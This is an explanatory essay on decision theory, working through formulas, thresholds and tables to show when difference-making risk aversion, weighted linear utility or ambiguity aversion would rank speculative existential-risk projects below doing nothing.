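# When risk aversion makes existential risk projects worse than doing nothing

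## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and some donors and foundations fund projects meant to make such disasters less likely. The standard case for these projects is based on their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Any single project has only a minute chance of deciding whether humanity survives. But according to this argument, so many people could live in the future that even a minute chance of securing it may be worth more than the near-certain benefits of handing out malaria nets.

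People who distrust this reasoning mostly conclude that the money should go to something safer. They could also conclude, more surprisingly, that doing nothing would be better than funding a project against extinction, because the project may backfire and raise the risk. Someone who gives enough extra weight to that possibility can reach this conclusion even if she accepts that the project has positive expected value. Whether she does depends on which kind of risk she is averse to, how strongly, and how much harm the project might do for each unit of good.

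In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, published a series of reports on alternatives to expected value that put the question in numerical form, beginning with *Causes and uncertainty*. In Laura Duffy's simulations for a later report, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, the more speculative existential risk projects ranked below doing nothing with even small amounts of some kinds of risk aversion.

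### Expected value and the do-nothing baseline

For outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected value is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

A risk-neutral person ranks her options by this sum alone. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For example, she would rather have $100 than equal chances of $50 and $150.

People can have different reasons for such a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup over a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so the second is worth nothing to her, and she is maximising expected enjoyment. The other enjoys each cup as much as the last, but he would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. His caution is about the gamble itself.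 This second kind of caution is enough to create the puzzle about existential risk, because a person may believe that the billionth life saved matters exactly as much as the first and still dislike long odds.

She also needs a baseline for measuring her own contribution. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference someone makes as how much better the outcome is if they act than if they do nothing. The definition compares whole outcomes, so personal involvement doesn't count in itself. In one of the paper's cases, a child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. A woman jumps in ahead of a man who is better placed to save the child. She causes the rescue, if it succeeds, but the outcome is worse than if she had let him jump in instead.

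"Doing nothing" is hard to define, because a donor who does nothing still has her money, and it will end up somewhere. Greaves and colleagues accept inaction as a baseline for the sake of argument, but add that if no coherent version of it exists, that counts against every attitude that relies on it. They also mention measuring only the difference between one action and another, but they think a risk-averse person who did this would have cyclic preferences. St Jules, in *Better difference-making views* (2024), suggests that inaction should no longer be the default and that potentially every option could serve as the point of comparison. The puzzle is usually posed with inaction as the baseline.

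A project is net negative under a decision rule if the rule ranks it below doing nothing. This is a much stronger criticism than ranking it below another project. A donor may think malaria nets are a better use of money than pandemic research and still be glad that someone funds the research. But if she thinks the research is net negative, she should prefer that the money go unspent.

### Three attitudes to risk

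Rethink Priorities introduces the subject with a choice between two buttons. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 9.9 lives for A and 12 for B, so a risk-neutral person presses B.

Many people feel drawn to A because whoever presses B will almost certainly save no one while ten people die. This preference reflects difference-making risk aversion, which gives extra weight to cases where one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.

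State-of-the-world risk aversion gives the extra weight to the worst ways the whole world could turn out, whoever causes them. It can recommend the opposite button. Suppose that the ten people are in danger for sure, that a separate disaster has a 1% chance of striking and killing 1,200, and that B would prevent the disaster. Pressing A leaves the worst possibility in place. Pressing B removes it, but the ten people will almost certainly die. A person intent on avoiding the worst may still choose B if the disaster would kill only 900, even though B's expected value would then be 9 lives, below A's 9.9. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude axiological risk aversion. They remark that one might well expect it to strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, though in general it can either strengthen or weaken that case.

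So we can't predict much about what someone will think of an existential risk project just from knowing that they are risk-averse. Two donors may both describe themselves as cautious but favor opposite choices, because one fears wasting her money and the other fears the end of the world.

But neither button is net negative. At worst, B changes nothing, and in one case out of a hundred it saves 1,200 people. Greaves and colleagues point out that difference-making risk aversion never leads a single agent to prefer an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. So a long shot that cannot do harm cannot rank below doing nothing, though it may rank below many other projects.

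A third option from Rethink Priorities, Option C, introduces the possibility of harm. It has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing the deaths of 1,800. The expected good is 36 lives and the expected harm is 18, so C has a net expected value of 18 lives, the highest of the three. Dividing the expected good by the expected harm gives a benefit-to-harm ratio, R, of 2. Expected value is positive when R is above 1. R also roughly indicates how much caution would lead a person to reject the option. Someone who gives each death she causes more than twice the weight of each life she saves will rate C below doing nothing.

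Another problem with C is that nobody is sure of its 3% chance of success or its 1% chance of harm. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to give extra weight to pessimistic estimates when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. In the classic illustration, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they need to draw. Suppose a less hopeful but still reasonable estimate for C puts the chances of success and harm at 2% each. The expected value is then 24 minus 36, a loss of 12 lives. One rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a weighted average of the expected values on the best and worst estimates. For C these are +18 and −12, so the average is negative when the pessimistic estimate gets more than 60% of the weight.

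Ambiguity aversion can also apply either to the difference one makes or to the state of the world, and the distinction matters for extinction. How much danger humanity faces is already extremely unclear, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that a project to reduce the danger would make the fate of the world even more ambiguous. But the difference the project itself makes is very hard to estimate.

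### Two example projects

Real projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of risk aversion, so it helps to use two simple hypothetical projects whose numbers stay fixed.

The speculative project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect on the probability of extinction. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 30% the size of a good one. These figures are placeholder settings for a very large AI safety project in Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model, a tool for comparing charitable projects. The cautious project is a made-up example for contrast. It has a 50% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 90% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 10% the size of a good one.

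The benefit-to-harm ratio R is (0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3), or about 7.8, for the speculative project and (0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1), or 90, for the cautious one. The chance of no effect does not affect either ratio, because it reduces the expected good and the expected harm in the same proportion.

These percentages do not determine how large the effects are. To put the projects on an equal footing, we assume each has an overall one-in-a-million chance of averting an extinction that would otherwise have happened. The speculative project has a good effect only 1.89% of the time (2.7% × 70%), so that effect must cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 18,900, or about 0.005 percentage points. The cautious project has a good effect 45% of the time, so it needs a cut of only 1 in 450,000. V stands for the value at stake, which is the same whether a project averts an extinction or causes one.

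| | Speculative project | Cautious project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect on the risk | 97.3% | 50% |
| Chance of lowering the risk | 1.89% | 45% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 0.81% | 5% |
| Chance of averting extinction | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of causing extinction | 1 in 7.8 million | 1 in 90 million |
| Benefit-to-harm ratio (R) | 7.8 | 90 |
| Expected value | 0.87 millionths of V | 0.99 millionths of V |
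| Chance of making no difference | 99.99989% | 99.99990% |

Both expected values are positive and close together. If V were ten billion lives, the speculative project would be worth about 8,700 lives and the cautious one about 9,900, a 14% difference that could easily fall within the error of any real estimate. A risk-neutral donor therefore has little reason to care which one she funds. But the speculative project is almost twelve times as likely to cause extinction, which may matter a great deal to a donor who is averse to doing harm.

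### No effect and no difference

In the bottom row of the table, the two projects have almost exactly the same chance of making no difference. This may look odd, since the cautious project is far more likely than the speculative one to change the risk of extinction.

A project can fail in two ways. It may have no effect, as when a research programme finds nothing or a government ignores its findings. Or it may change the probability of catastrophe but make no difference, because the catastrophe would have happened, or not happened, regardless. Suppose the probability of extinction is 10%, and the speculative project works and lowers it to about 9.995%. In 90% of cases humanity would have survived anyway, and in nearly all of the remaining 10% it dies out despite the project. Even when it works, the project averts extinction in only about one case in 18,900.

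Rethink Priorities built its model around the same distinction. In many simulated futures, no disaster occurs in the coming decades with or without the project, and in some, a disaster occurs despite it. The model records no benefit in either case. In other runs, the project backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. A difference-making risk-averse donor wants to know how often a project achieves nothing. Simply reducing a project's value by 30% to account for a 30% chance of failure would give the correct average but hide that frequency.

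Individual donors face even longer odds. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give and is convinced that preventing extinction is extraordinarily valuable. She puts the chance that her money would determine whether humanity survives at perhaps one in a trillion trillion. This probability of making a difference is distinct from the probability of extinction. Even if humanity had a 50% chance of surviving, Evie's chance of changing the outcome would still be minute.

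Certainty about the project's effect would not help much either. Suppose a project is guaranteed to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, with no chance of backfiring. We would ordinarily say that this project always works, but 99.9999% of the time it makes no difference to whether extinction happens.

Whether that is a concern depends on what counts as doing good. Rethink Priorities asks whether an existential risk project is valuable only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred, or whether lowering the probability is valuable in itself. If only preventing a catastrophe counts, the guaranteed project is also unlikely to do any good, and the cautious project's advantage lies almost entirely in its smaller chance of causing an extinction. If lowering the probability counts, the guaranteed project is certain to do some good, the cautious project has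 a 45% chance of doing so, and the speculative project has a chance of less than 2%. Duffy suspects that the right answer may lie somewhere in between, since a project can be a necessary but insufficient part of a series of efforts that together avert a catastrophe, though she adds that this case is hard to model.

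## Theory: thresholds when only catastrophes averted or caused count

Suppose a donor thinks her gift does good only if it averts an extinction, and does harm only if it causes one. For her, a project averts a loss of size V with probability g, causes a loss of size L with probability b, and otherwise makes no difference. Its expected value is gV − bL, and its benefit-to-harm ratio R is gV/(bL).

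Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities applies two decision rules to donors of this kind. Difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU) gives some results extra weight based on their rank from worst to best, and weighted linear utility (WLU) does so based on their size. Either rule can give a negative rating to a project with positive expected value, but DMREU is sensitive to how unlikely the project is to succeed, while WLU is sensitive to how much is at stake.

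### From ranked outcomes to ranked differences

DMREU adapts the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains REU with a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 units in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, and the probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected value is 4. We can reach the same total by building up from the worst case. The beachgoer is certain of at least 2 units, has an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and has a 40% chance of another 3 on top of that:

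2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4.

Buchak allows a person to shrink the probabilities in this second sum. Someone who cares more about the worse outcomes might square them, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16. The trip is then worth only 3.12. The guaranteed 2 units keep their full weight, and the value falls only because the chances of doing better count for less.

The function that shrinks the probabilities is the risk function, r. For outcomes with values u₁ to uₙ, ranked from worst to best, the general formula is

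REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as the second-worst outcome, and so on up the ranking. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, lists the conditions on r. It must equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and it must never decrease in between. If r is strictly convex, as squaring is, the person puts extra weight on the worst outcomes.

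The values in Buchak's formula describe whole outcomes. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies the same formula to the difference an action makes, ranking the possible differences from worst to best and then using the risk function as before. She uses this model to compare helping people with helping shrimp and chickens, and she and Duffy developed DMREU along the same lines.

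Doing nothing scores zero under DMREU, however dangerous the world is. Buchak notes that people who want to make the most difference with their own money by definition assume a "flat" status quo, meaning one with no risk of its own. The danger humanity already faces therefore affects a project's rating only by helping determine g and b.

In one of Clatterbuck's examples, risk aversion turns a good bet into a bad one. A bet on a fair coin pays $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and the person values every dollar equally, so her expected gain is $50. If she squares her probabilities, she starts from the $100 loss and weights the 0.5 chance of doing $300 better at only 0.25. The bet is then worth −100 + (0.25 × 300) = −$25, and she should refuse it.

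The existential risk project works the same way at much longer odds. The donor is certain of a result no worse than −L. With probability 1 − b she avoids the harm and does better than that by L, which brings her back to zero. With probability g she gains a further V. Therefore

DMREU = −L + r(1 − b)L + r(g)V = r(g)V − L[1 − r(1 − b)].

The weight on averting the catastrophe is r(g), and the weight on causing one is 1 − r(1 − b). For a risk-neutral donor, these weights are g and b.

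### Why a high chance of achieving nothing is not enough

If the project cannot do harm, b is zero, so r(1 − b) = r(1) = 1. The second term disappears, leaving r(g)V, which can't be negative, however steep the risk function or small the chance of success.

A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives and no chance of backfiring has an expected value of 10,000 lives. A donor who squares her probabilities treats the chance of success as one in a trillion, so she values the project at a hundredth of a life. She would rather fund almost any other charity, but she still prefers this project to doing nothing.

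Clatterbuck's shrimp example has the same structure. She imagines a programme that would produce 1,000,000 units of benefit if shrimp are sentient and none if they aren't, and she puts the probability of sentience at 10%. Squaring that probability cuts the programme's value from 100,000 to 10,000. A programme certain to give people 40,000 units of benefit is now better than helping shrimp, but helping shrimp is still better than doing nothing.

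In the button example from the previous section, squaring reduces the rating of Option B, the harmless long shot, from 12 lives to 0.12, which is still above zero. Option C is three times as likely to save 1,200 people, but it might also kill 1,800. Squaring cuts the weight on C's success from 3% to 0.09% and raises the weight on its harm from 1% to 1.99%, so its rating falls from +18 lives to about −35.

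So a high chance of making no difference contributes to the reversal only indirectly. When success is unlikely, the risk function removes most of its weight, while a chance of harm gets slightly more than its full weight. If success is unlikely enough, a smaller chance of harm outweighs it. But if there is no chance of harm, nothing offsets the reduced benefit, so the reversal doesn't occur.

### Deriving the threshold

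Squaring is a strong form of risk aversion. To find the least risk aversion that would make a project worse than doing nothing, let r(p) = p^a, where a is the risk exponent. An exponent of 1 is risk-neutral, 2 is squaring, and values in between are milder forms of risk aversion.

When b is very small, 1 − (1 − b)^a is almost exactly ab, so

DMREU ≈ g^a V − abL.

The rating changes sign where g^a V = abL. Dividing both sides by bL and separating one factor of g from g^a gives R × g^(a − 1) = a. In logarithms, the condition is

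(a − 1) ln(1/g) + ln a = ln R.

The left side is zero when a is 1 and rises steadily with a. A project with R above 1, some chance of harm and less than certain success therefore has exactly one threshold. Donors rate such a project better than doing nothing if their exponent is below the threshold, and worse if it is above.

The speculative project has a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction and an R of 7.8, so ln(1/g) is 13.8 and ln R is 2.05. The equation gives an exponent of about 1.14. Nearly all of the effect comes from the low chance of success, since the first term on the left contributes 1.92 and the second only 0.13.

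A donor exactly at the threshold treats both the one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction and the 1-in-7.8-million chance of causing it as if they were 1 in 6.8 million, so the two cancel. She has divided the chance of success by 6.8 but increased the chance of harm by only 14%. Under DMREU, then, a donor who rejects the project does so mostly because she gives little weight to the chance of success, and only slightly because she gives extra weight to the chance of harm.

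The next table shows how the ratings change if ten billion lives are at stake. The units are risk-weighted lives, so only the first row gives ordinary expected values.

| Risk exponent (a) | Speculative project | Cautious project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | +8,700 | +9,900 |
| 1.1 | +1,100 | +2,400 |
| 1.2 | −900 | +500 |
| 1.4 | −1,800 | −120 |

The speculative project loses most of its value well before risk aversion makes it worse than doing nothing. At an exponent of 1.1, it is still better than doing nothing but has lost seven-eighths of its expected value, so a donor that risk-averse would probably give her money to something else.

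Halving the speculative project's chance of backfiring doubles R to 15.6 but raises the threshold only from 1.14 to 1.19. The equation uses the logarithm of R, and at one-in-a-million odds even a large increase in R raises the threshold exponent only slightly.

### What the exponent means in an ordinary choice

It is hard to say whether an exponent of 1.14 is high or low. Rethink Priorities translates DMREU's risk levels into a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble once its probability of success reaches 1%, and the more risk-averse someone is, the higher the probability they require.

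With exponent a, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 1,000 × p^a. The two are equal when p^a = 0.01, so the probability she demands is

p = 0.01^(1/a).

The speculative project's threshold of 1.14 corresponds to about a 1.8% chance of saving 1,000 people. A donor who demands a higher chance than that before giving up saving ten people for certain will rate the project net negative. The table below gives the thresholds for both projects at three different chances of averting extinction, with R held fixed in each case. The percentages are the chances of saving 1,000 people that a donor at each threshold would demand.

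| Chance of averting extinction | Speculative project (R = 7.8) | Cautious project (R = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | a = 1.26, or 2.6% | a = 1.58, or 5.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | a = 1.14, or 1.8% | a = 1.31, or 2.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | a = 1.09, or 1.5% | a = 1.21, or 2.2% |

These demands seem modest. A person who insists on a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people is asking for an average of 20 lives in exchange for 10 certain ones. Yet she would have to conclude that the speculative project, at one in a million, is worse than leaving the money unspent. In Duffy's simulations for Rethink Priorities, a donor who demands at least 3% would not fund any of the existential risk projects considered. The cautious project at one in a million becomes worse than doing nothing at almost the same point, although Duffy's projects were based on different numbers.

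We can also turn the equation around and ask how good a project's benefit-to-harm ratio must be to satisfy a given donor. The condition is that R must exceed a(1/g)^(a − 1). For a project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, the requirement rises extremely quickly:

| Chance of saving 1,000 people demanded | Risk exponent (a) | R needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.18 | 14 |
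| 3% | 1.31 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.54 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 million |

It is unclear how anyone could show that a real project is 2,600 times as likely to avert an extinction as to cause one, let alone two million times. No plausible evidence about backfire could satisfy a donor who demands 5% or more, so the details of a particular project hardly matter for her decision.

According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6 and an exponent of about 2.6. Someone this cautious would demand a 17% chance of saving the 1,000, and would need an R of about eight billion before funding a one-in-a-million project. Our two projects become net negative at much lower levels of risk aversion. The speculative project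 does so for someone who cares 1.2 times as much about the worse half, and the cautious one for someone who cares 1.5 times as much. But Buchak was discussing the whole outcomes of choices made on behalf of other people. She did not say that it is reasonable to be this cautious about the difference one makes oneself.

### How much depends on the power function

These thresholds also assume that r keeps the form p^a at very small probabilities, and we cannot test this with the choice between 10 and 1,000 lives. The function p^a shrinks smaller probabilities proportionally more. At an exponent of 1.14, it reduces a chance of 1 in 100 by a factor of about 1.9, but a chance of one in a million by a factor of 6.8. Buchak's theory doesn't require this, because her conditions on r leave its behaviour near zero almost entirely open.

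A donor with the risk function r(p) = ½p + ½p², which is halfway between risk neutrality and squaring, demands a 2.0% chance of saving 1,000 people in the ordinary choice. That makes her slightly more cautious there than someone at the speculative project's threshold. But for tiny probabilities the p² term is negligible, and she never cuts the weight on success by more than half. She raises the weight on a tiny chance of harm by half. She therefore approves of any project with an R above 3, however small its chance of success, and rates the speculative project at about +3,100 lives.

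So two donors may make almost the same choice between saving 10 people and gambling on 1,000, and still disagree about whether the speculative project is worse than nothing. We can't infer from their choices at 1% or 2% how they would, or should, treat a chance of one in a million. Some people may even give a remote success more weight than its probability, because they have what Buchak describes as a common "S-shaped" attitude, which makes people risk-seeking about small probabilities.

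The power function is still a defensible choice because it is simple, needs only one number, and includes Buchak's own working example of squaring. But the figures in the tables depend on it. The weaker result, that a project with no chance of harm never has a value below zero, holds for every risk function.

### Splitting a project among many donors

In the table of thresholds, a project becomes harder to justify as its chance of averting extinction shrinks, even though R stays the same. This has an odd consequence for donors who share a project's cost.

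Suppose a donor with an exponent of 1.12 could pay for the whole speculative project herself. With ten billion lives at stake, she would rate it at about +465 lives, so she would rather fund it than do nothing. Now suppose a thousand donors with the same exponent split the cost equally, and each gift carries a thousandth of the project's chances of averting and of causing extinction. Each donor would rate her own gift at about −0.6 lives, so all of them would prefer to keep their money.

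The threshold is even lower for an individual giving a small sum. If Evie's $1,000 has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of deciding humanity's fate, and the same R as the speculative project (7.8), her gift becomes net negative at an exponent of 1.04. At that exponent, she demands only a 1.2% chance of saving the 1,000 people, where a risk-neutral person demands 1%.

This happens because Buchak's theory, REU, violates an axiom called betweenness, as Rethink Priorities notes in a post on its own approach to uncertainty. Under the usual form of this axiom, a lottery between two options can't be better than both or worse than both. Each of the thousand gifts is in effect a lottery with a one in a thousand chance of the whole project and otherwise nothing. The donors rate the whole project at +465 and nothing at zero, so betweenness would require each gift's rating to be between those values,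 but under DMREU it is below both.

Combining projects, by contrast, raises the threshold. A foundation that backs a thousand independent speculative projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, has a chance of nearly 1 in 1,000 overall. The threshold is 1.26 for the whole collection and 1.14 for each project alone. Clatterbuck makes a similar point about animals. Someone who hesitates to spend money on shrimp because they may not be sentient might agree to divide it among shrimp, honeybees and several kinds of farmed insect, since the chance that at least one of these is sentient is higher than the chance that shrimp are. She warns that this works only if the bets are sufficiently independent. If a thousand projects rest on the same theory of what will go wrong, they may all fail or backfire together.

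A donor who uses DMREU therefore has to decide whether to evaluate her own donation, the whole project, or everything that she and like-minded people fund, because the rule doesn't specify which. In Buchak's account, donors choose between an individual and a collective view of giving before asking which attitude to risk is appropriate. For donors near the threshold, this choice can determine whether a project is worth having.

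### Weighted linear utility: the size of the stakes

WLU avoids both the dependence on tiny probabilities and the problem with shared projects. Rethink Priorities takes the rule from Bottomley and Williamson's *Rational risk-aversion* (2023). WLU gives each result a weight that depends on how good or bad it is, instead of ranking the results.

The exact weights appear in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, which explains the figures behind its recommendations to donors. For a result with value v, and with c read as an exponent, they are

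w = 1 / (1 + |v|^c) if v is zero or positive,

w = 2 − 1 / (1 + |v|^c) if v is negative.

The number c sets the strength of the risk aversion. A result's weight falls towards 0 as its benefit grows and rises towards 2 as its harm grows. A project's rating is the sum of its results' values, each multiplied by its probability and weight, divided by the average weight.

Suppose ten billion lives are at stake and c is 0.1. Ten billion to the power of 0.1 is 10, so the benefit's weight is 1/11 (about 0.09) and the harm's weight is 21/11 (about 1.91). Each life lost therefore counts 21 times as much as each life saved. As with DMREU, the weighting changes the benefit more, cutting it by ten-elevenths while not quite doubling the harm.

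To find the sign of the rating we can ignore the average weight, because dividing by a positive number never turns a positive rating negative. We can also ignore the cases where the project makes no difference, because their value is zero and any weight times zero is still zero. What remains is

g × w(V) × V − b × w(−L) × L.

This is negative exactly when w(−L)/w(V), the weight on harm relative to the weight on benefit, is greater than R, the benefit-to-harm ratio. In our example the relative weight is 21, so the speculative project, with an R of 7.8, is net negative at about −1,500 weighted lives. The cautious project, with an R of 90, is still worth about +700.

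The verdict no longer depends on the chance that the project makes no difference. If both g and b became a thousand times smaller, R and the verdict would stay the same. A thousand donors who share the cost of a project will therefore agree with a single donor who pays for all of it, as long as they all have the same c. WLU does give up a different axiom, which according to Rethink Priorities is homotheticity. This axiom concerns what happens when each available option is mixed with the worst possible outcome.

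When a project would avert or cause a loss of the same size, the relative weight simplifies to 1 + 2V^c. Setting this equal to R gives the threshold

c = ln((R − 1)/2) / ln V,

provided that R is above 3. If ten billion lives are at stake, the speculative project becomes net negative at a c of about 0.053 and the cautious one at about 0.165. If a quadrillion lives are at stake, the thresholds fall to 0.035 and 0.110.

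Larger stakes thus make the project easier to reject under WLU, which reverses the standard argument from the size of the future population. Under expected value, a larger population always strengthens a case that is already positive, but under WLU it can make the project worse than doing nothing. A donor with a c of 0.04 would fund the speculative project if ten billion lives were at stake, because each life lost would count 6 times as much as each life saved, which is less than the project's R of 7.8. If a quadrillion lives were at stake, each life lost would count 9 times as much, and she would rather do nothing. This can't happen under DMREU, because multiplying both V and L by a hundred thousand multiplies a project's rating by the same amount and doesn't change its sign.

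The dependence on size also means that a value of c is meaningful only relative to a unit of measurement. If we count life-years instead of lives, and each life lasts fifty years, the ten billion lives become 500 billion life-years. The speculative project's threshold then falls from 0.053 to 0.045, although the project and the donor are the same. Two WLU results can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same units.

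The formula is also slightly inconsistent with Rethink Priorities' statement that WLU reduces to expected value when c is 0. Any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, so if c is an exponent, setting it to 0 gives every benefit a weight of 1/2 and every harm a weight of 3/2. A project with an R below 3 would then be net negative even at the supposedly neutral setting. The statement would be correct if c multiplied the size of the result, so that a benefit's weight was 1/(1 + c|v|). The relative weight would then be 1 + 2cV, and the thresholds would be far lower. The chance of no difference would still drop out of the calculation, and larger stakes would still make the project easier to reject.

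Rethink Priorities observes that in practice WLU seems to give long shots negative values. The derivation suggests that this comes from combining enormous stakes with a risk of harm, rather than from the low probability of success. A long shot that can't do harm always gets a positive value, because the weight on a benefit never reaches zero. But people usually consider long shots only when the potential benefit is enormous, and a project that could save the whole future can usually endanger it too.

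### Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero

Some people who distrust long odds prefer a simpler rule, which is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero and then maximise expected value as usual.

With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, this rule removes both the speculative project's chance of averting extinction and its chance of causing it. The project's rating is zero, so for this donor it is no better or worse than doing nothing.

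A cut-off between the two probabilities would make the project look better. If the donor ignores chances below 1 in 5 million, the speculative project's one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction still counts, but its 1-in-7.8-million chance of causing extinction does not, so the project's value rises from 0.87 to 1 millionth of V. Ignoring small chances can produce a negative rating only if the harm is more likely than the benefit, with the harm above the cut-off and the benefit below it. For such a project to have positive expected value, the catastrophe it might avert must be larger than the one it might cause. Neither of our examples meets this condition, because the same future is at stake both ways.

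Rounding has an obvious weakness at the cut-off. In Rethink Priorities' example, a chance of 1 in 100 billion gets no weight, while a chance of 1.0000001 in 100 billion may dominate the decision if the prize is large enough. Rounding violates the axiom of continuity, which says that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Rethink Priorities knows of no solid argument for any particular cut-off beyond checking whether the resulting verdicts seem acceptable.

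## Theory: when changes in risk, or the state of the whole world, count

Under DMREU and WLU, a donor gets credit only if humanity would have died out without her gift and survives with it. A DMREU donor who squares her probabilities would therefore rate even a guaranteed cut in the probability of extinction from 10% to 9% at only a hundredth of its expected value. In a report on the value of existential risk projects to the next few generations alone, Rethink Priorities (2023) concedes that one could quite reasonably call this too risk-averse.

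A donor who agrees can credit a project for changing the probability of extinction, whether or not the change turns out to matter. Or she can consider how the whole world is likely to turn out, rather than her own contribution to it. Crediting changes in probability makes it harder for risk aversion to make a project worse than doing nothing. If she considers the whole world instead, this can happen only if nobody knows whether the project lowers the risk on balance, or if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

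### Crediting a project for changing the odds

Under expected difference made (EDM), the value of a change in the probability of extinction is proportional to the size of the change. If ten billion lives are at stake, a guaranteed reduction of one in a million is worth 10,000 lives to every donor, however risk-averse, because the size of the reduction is certain.

A donor to a real project doesn't know how it will change the probability of extinction or whether extinction will then happen. DMREU merges these two uncertainties into one tiny chance of averting extinction. EDM treats them separately. It takes a risk-neutral average over whether extinction happens, and applies extra caution, called ambiguity aversion, only to how the project changes the probability.

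The simplest rule for ambiguity aversion, which we applied to Option C, takes a weighted average of the best and worst estimates. If the speculative project works, it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 18,900, which is worth about 529,000 lives. If it backfires, the harm is 30% as large, or about 159,000 lives. The average is negative when the pessimistic estimate gets more than 77% of the weight. For the cautious project, whose backfires are a tenth the size of its successes, the threshold is 91%.

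But this rule ignores the most likely result, that the speculative project has no effect. It would give the same answer if the chance of no effect were 10% instead of 97.3%. A donor with even rough probabilities for the different estimates can use them by ranking the possible changes in risk from worst to best and weighting them with the same power function as before. Rethink Priorities' version of EDM also puts disproportionate weight on the worst expected results, and the power function allows a direct comparison between EDM and DMREU.

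Let q be the chance that the project lowers the risk, k the chance that it raises the risk, D the size of the cut if it works, and h the size of a backfire relative to a success. The rating is then

EDM = V × D × {q^a − h[1 − (1 − k)^a]}.

This is the DMREU formula with different probabilities. A donor using DMREU applies the exponent to the one-in-a-million chance that the project averts extinction, while one using EDM applies it to the 1.89% or 45% chance that the project lowers the risk. The table gives the results with ten billion lives at stake.

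| Exponent (a) | Chance of saving 1,000 people demanded | Speculative project | Cautious project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +8,700 | +9,900 |
| 1.2 | 2.2% | +3,000 | +8,400 |
| 1.4 | 3.7% | +250 | +7,100 |
| 2 | 10% | −2,400 | +4,300 |
| 5 | 40% | −6,300 | −90 |

Under EDM, the speculative project becomes net negative at an exponent of about 1.43, which corresponds to requiring a 4% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the chance to save ten for certain. The cautious project becomes net negative at about 4.8, which corresponds to requiring a 38% chance. Under DMREU, the thresholds were 1.14 and 1.31. A donor with an exponent of about 2.6, at the edge of what Buchak considers reasonable caution, would reject both projects under DMREU but still fund the cautious one under EDM.

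### Why the gap between the projects widens

Under DMREU, the two projects have the same one-in-a-million chance of doing any good, so the exponent shrinks that chance equally for both. They differ only in their benefit-to-harm ratios, 7.8 and 90. Under EDM, the cautious project also benefits from being far more likely to work. Squaring divides the speculative project's 1.89% chance of success by 53, but the cautious project's 45% chance by only 2.2.

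We can separate the effects of the two advantages by giving them to the speculative project one at a time. If its backfires were mild enough to raise its ratio to 90, its threshold would rise from 1.43 to about 1.96. If instead it had the cautious project's chances of helping and backfiring, but its backfires were large enough to keep its ratio at 7.8, its threshold would be about 2.5. The cautious project has both advantages, and they reinforce each other.

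V and D multiply the whole formula, so neither affects the sign. EDM therefore partly solves the problem of shared projects. If a thousand donors split the cost, and each gift has the same chance of working but changes the risk by a thousandth as much, they all agree with someone who pays for the whole project about whether it is better than doing nothing. But a small gift may instead have a thousandth of the chance of deciding whether the project goes ahead, in which case the speculative project's threshold for each donor falls to about 1.17.

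EDM has its own weakness, which is that the donor must decide which of her uncertainties count as ambiguity. Suppose the speculative project's 2.7% chance of having any effect were a known chance, like the chance that a roulette ball lands in one particular pocket out of 37. The donor would then average over it in the ordinary way and be cautious only about whether the effect would be good or bad. Her threshold would be 4.1 instead of 1.43, even though every overall probability would be the same. In fact the 2.7% is a guess, so it seems right to treat some of that uncertainty as ambiguity. The verdict on the speculative project depends on how much, which is unclear.

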